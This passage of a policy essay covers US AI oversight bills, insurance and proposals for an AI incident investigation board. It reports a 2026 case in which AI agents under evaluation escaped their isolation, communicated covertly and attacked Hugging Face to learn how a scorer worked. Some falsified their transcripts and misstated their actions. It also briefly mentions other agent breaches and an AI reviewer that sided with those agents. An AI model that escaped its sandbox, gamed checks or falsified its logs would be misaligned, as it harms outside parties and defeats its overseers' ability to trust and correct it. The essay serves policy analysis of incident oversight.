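On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a separate bill drawn from the draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) bases outside checks on the developer's size. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own published safety framework. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework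 was good enough.

The verifier would report to the Commerce Department and the developer simultaneously at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe its corrections, and the verifier another seven to say whether it considered them adequate. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the verifier would have to file a supplementary report within seven days. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. These deadlines suit a system that changes daily much better than a yearly audit does.

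The bill goes further on independence than the 2021 paper does. A developer and its compliance auditor could not hold a financial interest in each other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the audit's results. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding, and the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report on their independence every year. Verifiers would also have a strong reason to document problems, because a verifier would lose its license if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to make the corrections it recommended.

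Developers would still choose their own auditors and verifiers. A ban on payment by results does not stop a company from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year. Verifiers would also propose their own benchmarks and methods for federal approval, so a developer could look for the approved verifier whose methods suited it best. Congress could deal with both problems by having the Commerce Department assign the verifiers and pay them from fees collected from developers.

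The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no further action as of early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by September 17. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

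The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office says the bill targets the California, New York and Illinois measures. It would not help the cleaner, because it covers frontier developers and catastrophic risks, not a bank that wrongly refuses a loan based on a scoring model.

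### Insurance

Under recommendation 13, insurers would compensate people for AI failures and set conditions for covering a system. Shneiderman's example is construction, where insurers have long required builders to follow codes for structural strength, fire safety and flood protection. He wants similar codes for software, an idea he takes from Carl Landwehr's proposal for "a building code for building code".

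Falco and colleagues think insurers could spread audits quickly because most companies depend on insurance. An insurer could refuse to cover a system without a risk assessment and continuous logs. It would want the logs partly to work out who should pay. They imagine a self-driving car that crashes because a local garage's repair of a flat tire threw off its sensors. To assign the cost, insurers would need a record of everyone who had worked on the car, each with their own accreditation and insurance.

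Insurers have both added and restricted coverage for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has covered poor performance by AI models since 2018, and in 2025 a start-up called Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when AI tools malfunction. But in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies.

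Excluding AI from general insurance policies could help Shneiderman's plan. A company may then buy separate cover for AI, and the insurer selling it can insist on tests and logs. But if that cover costs too much, the company may go without, and no insurer will have any influence over it. Price is likely to be a problem for the largest risks, because insurers have no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the long records they use to estimate the cost of fires.

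### Campaign groups and professional bodies

Recommendation 14 concerns civil society groups, which rely mainly on publicity. Shneiderman's example is the Algorithmic Justice League, founded by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, whose tests had shown that commercial facial analysis products made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. He credits the group with getting large technology companies to reduce racial and gender bias in their products within two years. He also thinks its pressure influenced leading companies to halt sales of facial recognition to police in spring 2020, though he notes that they did so during an intense movement against police racial bias.

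Buolamwini could test those products because outsiders could submit photographs and count the mistakes. A campaign group cannot test a bank's loan model this way unless the bank or a regulator gives it access, so this kind of pressure works best on products that anyone can try.

Shneiderman also urged such groups to move from writing principles to working out how companies should put them into practice. Fathom, a US nonprofit, has done something like this. It says it developed the independent verification model, and it has promoted the idea to policymakers across the country. Philanthropists fund Fathom, and it takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers.

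Recommendation 15 covers professional organizations and research institutes, which write standards and supply expertise. Shneiderman repeats skeptics' warning that industry experts and leaders often dominate professional organizations and may push for less restrictive standards. He proposes involving a wider range of people and reporting openly on failures. He concedes that academic research centers have far smaller budgets, systems and datasets than the leading companies. In 2021 he hoped that industry-supported research centers could contribute to better governance. He named two, including OpenAI, which is now among the companies that the FRONTIER Act is meant to regulate.

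Industry influence over standards would matter more if the bill passed, because large developers would have to explain how their safety frameworks incorporate "widely-accepted" practices, including those of their own industry. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, but it would need its own experts to know whether an industry practice was too weak.

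## What AI incidents since 2023 show about an investigation board

In early 2023 Shneiderman returned to the idea of a National Algorithms Safety Board in an essay for The Hill. *Op/ed* (Shneiderman, 2023) left open whether Congress should set up a new board modeled on the NTSB or existing agencies, such as the FDA, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, should do the work. He had already said in 2019 that the board might not work exactly like the NTSB and could be a "SWAT team" of people who understand algorithms, the technology news site GeekWire reported.

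He was also lead author of a brief on safer algorithmic systems from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. ACM (2023) summarized the brief in three recommendations: more research on testing, audit trails and monitoring; stronger safety cultures; and independent oversight within both government and organizations. The three recommendations do not include an investigation board. According to VentureBeat, the brief also borrows two practices from cybersecurity, with companies hiring experts to try to break their systems and rewarding users who report serious errors.

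One of the essay's examples is the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. On both flights, software meant to prevent a stall acted on a false sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Washington Post's *Safeguarding the safeguards in an era of increasing automation* (2019) argued that regulators should give extra review to systems that take control away from people, which is close to Shneiderman's view.

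The crashes are weak evidence for a new board, though. Accident investigators already had authority over the planes and had flight recorders. Within weeks of the first crash, Boeing and the FAA knew that the software was probably involved, but airlines kept flying the plane until the second crash. The failures were in certifying the plane and responding to the first crash, and another investigator probably would not have fixed either. The events of July 2026 are a better test, because no investigator had clear authority over them.

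### The breach of Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack by running tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to be sealed off from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within five days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

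ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets cannot be broken in the intended way, and agents stuck on those looked for ways to cheat. The agents expected an automated scorer to check how they had reached their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to fool.

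A warning had come on June 26, when agents gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system and used it to leave one another messages. On July 4 their activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests and moved to a fresh copy of the system, erasing the messages. It approved a restart on July 7, and by the next day agents were communicating again.

Shneiderman's internal review boards are meant to discuss near misses like this one. A board that asked what the agents had been doing, as well as how they had gained access, might have delayed the restart. It is unclear how much OpenAI's staff understood at that point.

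Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

### An investigation by consent

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The company gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and twice invited them back to fill gaps. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The resulting 91-page analysis was published the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

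METR and Redwood could therefore say a good deal about what the agents did and why, but much less about OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, the quality of the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. The agreement also excluded events outside the agreed dates, although agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13.

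An NTSB investigation would normally cover all of this. If a plane crashed after an airline had grounded it, inspected it and returned it to service, investigators would ask who approved the return and on what evidence.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general terms of the engagement. METR states that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. More troubling than the redactions is a pressure that the investigators, to their credit, disclose in a footnote. They knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings. The NTSB does not face this pressure, because it does not need an invitation from Boeing to investigate again.

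METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Researchers would try to trace misbehavior to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A company might agree to that once, when the whole industry is watching, but it is hard to see why it would agree routinely.

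### Reporting rules that missed the breach

California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, gives large developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, an official at that office said the breach "did not meet the threshold". The law mainly covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers dangerously deceptive behavior by a model, but only outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents were being evaluated.

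Legislators made that exclusion because testers deliberately provoke bad behavior, and requiring a report of every instance would overwhelm the state and punish the companies that test most. But the exclusion should end when a model gets out of the test environment.

OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities. But EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation or make developers share what they learn with the rest of the industry, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organization GovAI.

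The US government began to fill the gap in October. After Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, a White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Three federal agencies then published guidance on incidents during the training and testing of agents. As Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the guidance's central definition is of a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The guidance defines near misses separately and gives them their own reporting channels.

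The Hugging Face breach would clearly count, and the events of late June probably would too. But the guidance is voluntary, and the task force was still designing its reporting process in mid-October.

### Proposals for a federal investigator

The breach led to several demands for an official inquiry. A coalition of AI policy, safety and research leaders asked the Trump administration to open one with the help of independent auditors (MacKenzie, *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*). In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, began his own inquiry, complaining that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). He sent the company a letter with sixteen questions and a deadline. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* pointed out that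 such a letter is not a subpoena, and that companies often answer with documents that reveal nothing. By then OpenAI was asking Congress to require written notice whenever a model gets around security controls.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a more permanent federal body in The Guardian on September 8. Modeled on the NTSB, it could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would open an investigation only on clear triggers and would limit it to the incident. The law could also shield some confidential information and give one agency priority, so that a company did not face several inquiries at once. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes the essay at length.

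Later that month Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, with no more than three from one party. The NTSB has the same arrangement. According to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the board could subpoena witnesses, employ engineers and forensic specialists, and examine near misses and gaps in federal regulation, but it would not assign legal fault.

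Markey's board would have firmer powers than Shneiderman's 2016 design, which did not settle whether the board could issue subpoenas and allowed industry to set it up. But its scope would be much narrower, covering only hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether Hugging Face counts as either, and a bank's loan model does not. Shneiderman wanted a board that could also investigate failures in hiring, lending and criminal justice that don't attract senators' attention.

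Arnold and Llerena's version is broader because it would cover all serious AI incidents, but its reach would depend on what triggers an investigation. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, has also recommended an independent investigation agency, which would receive compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports and reports through a channel open to the public. The public channel matters most for Shneiderman's original purpose, because it is the only one that someone wrongly refused a loan could use.

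GovAI focuses on the reporting rules. It recommends that they cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases. Developers would have to preserve specified data and plan how to fix failures, and someone would check that they had done so. Shneiderman wanted his board to make the same kind of check on its recommendations.

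None of these accounts of the GovAI brief, the Guardian essay and Markey's bill mentions Shneiderman. Arnold and Llerena cite the NTSB itself, which anyone could use as a model, so the resemblance to his proposal is not evidence that he influenced them.

In November a bipartisan group of lawmakers proposed another cyber and AI review board, along with safeguards for the government's own AI agents, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Like Markey's bill and the FRONTIER Act, this bill has only until early January to pass.

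The next Congress may be more receptive. At a House hearing on December 2, Democrats promised investigations and new rules starting in January (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Republicans preferred to start with existing law. Representative Eric Burlison asked how effective a regulation could be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed by then.

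That objection is fair against detailed technical rules but much weaker against an investigation board. Lawmakers don't have to predict what the next model will look like to let investigators demand records. Existing law also has a gap, because the main federal hacking statute requires intent to gain unauthorized access, and in many of these incidents no person asked the agent to break in. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who urged Congress to use the laws it has, told the same hearing that the incidents "trace back to human decisions" about sandboxes, credentials and objectives. Shneiderman has been saying much the same since 2016. This is also a good reason to have someone investigate those decisions, which METR's agreement largely kept it from examining.

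### How well the aviation model fits

Aviation is only one possible model. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a review that draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, describes how reports can help prevent repeat incidents, reveal new risks, test whether safeguards work and give insurers a basis for their prices. Investigating one disaster is a good way to prevent a repeat but a poor basis for insurance prices, because insurers need to know how often things go wrong. The review counts near misses as incidents, but it found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

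The comparison with aviation is weakest at the start of an investigation because, as Shneiderman conceded in 2016, algorithmic accidents are harder to see than crashes. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency, and the company learned of it in August. It told the government on September 10 by writing to a general email inbox, according to Johnson. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company detected it in late September. California's 15-day reporting period would not help in such cases because it starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that searches its logs less often will have less to report.

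The records are also less trustworthy than a flight recorder's. The agents in the Hugging Face case extensively researched how to falsify their own transcripts. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, they had made at least one entry misstate what they had done. These were small and easily spotted trials, and METR saw no successful rewriting of the transcripts afterward. Still, Shneiderman designed his audit trail for systems that do not interfere with it. The October guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, which looks like a minimum after this case.

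A board would also need someone to read the logs. METR had too many long transcripts for three people to read, so it relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The AI analysts made errors that the investigators missed for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol often sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading, and METR could not rule out that it had lied, though it found no specific case. The tools that Shneiderman wanted for searching logs now exist, but a board would be wise to use models from a company it was not investigating.

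A board would also need someone to act on its findings, because collecting data on near misses is not enough, even in aviation. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times in a little over three years. The FAA had the data but had not acted on it.

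The NTSB's recommendations had mixed results. In March 2025 it urged the FAA to close part of the helicopter route when certain runways were in use, and the FAA did so within days. The NTSB completed its investigation in January 2026 and made 50 recommendations. One was for equipment that shows pilots the aircraft around them, which the NTSB had been recommending for well over a decade. The Senate passed the first bill to require wide use of this equipment, but in February 2026 the bill fell short of the two-thirds vote it needed in the House.

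So even the most respected investigator in the country, after the deadliest US air accident in more than two decades, got a quick decision from a regulator but could not get Congress to make a costly one. An AI board would be in a weaker position, because no equivalent of the FAA could act on most of its recommendations. GovAI's proposal to make developers plan their fixes, and to have someone check them, would fill part of this gap without turning the board into a regulator.

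### Candor and lawsuits

The conflict between lawsuits and safety investigations extends to incident reports. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed and what the engineers knew would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor.

A good report can also help a company in court. If the law expects developers to take reasonable care, a prompt report, a serious search for the cause and a documented fix are evidence of that care. A company that hides an incident risks looking far worse when someone else reveals it. In July, for example, Hugging Face revealed an attack five days before OpenAI explained where it had come from.

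This reply works best for companies that behaved well. A developer that ignored a warning and restarted its tests would document its own negligence by reporting the incident, and its lawyers would warn it of that. A voluntary system is therefore least likely to receive the reports most worth reading, so reporting of serious incidents has to be compulsory. Some legal protection would make those reports more honest.

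The protection can be narrow. The law that keeps the NTSB's conclusions about a crash out of court does not stop victims' lawyers from obtaining the airline's own records and questioning its staff. Congress could likewise keep an AI board's findings out of court but let courts use logs and emails as evidence. GovAI suggests piloting "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports. A pilot is sensible because nobody yet knows how much protection developers need before they will speak freely, and too much would let them escape liability just by filing a report.
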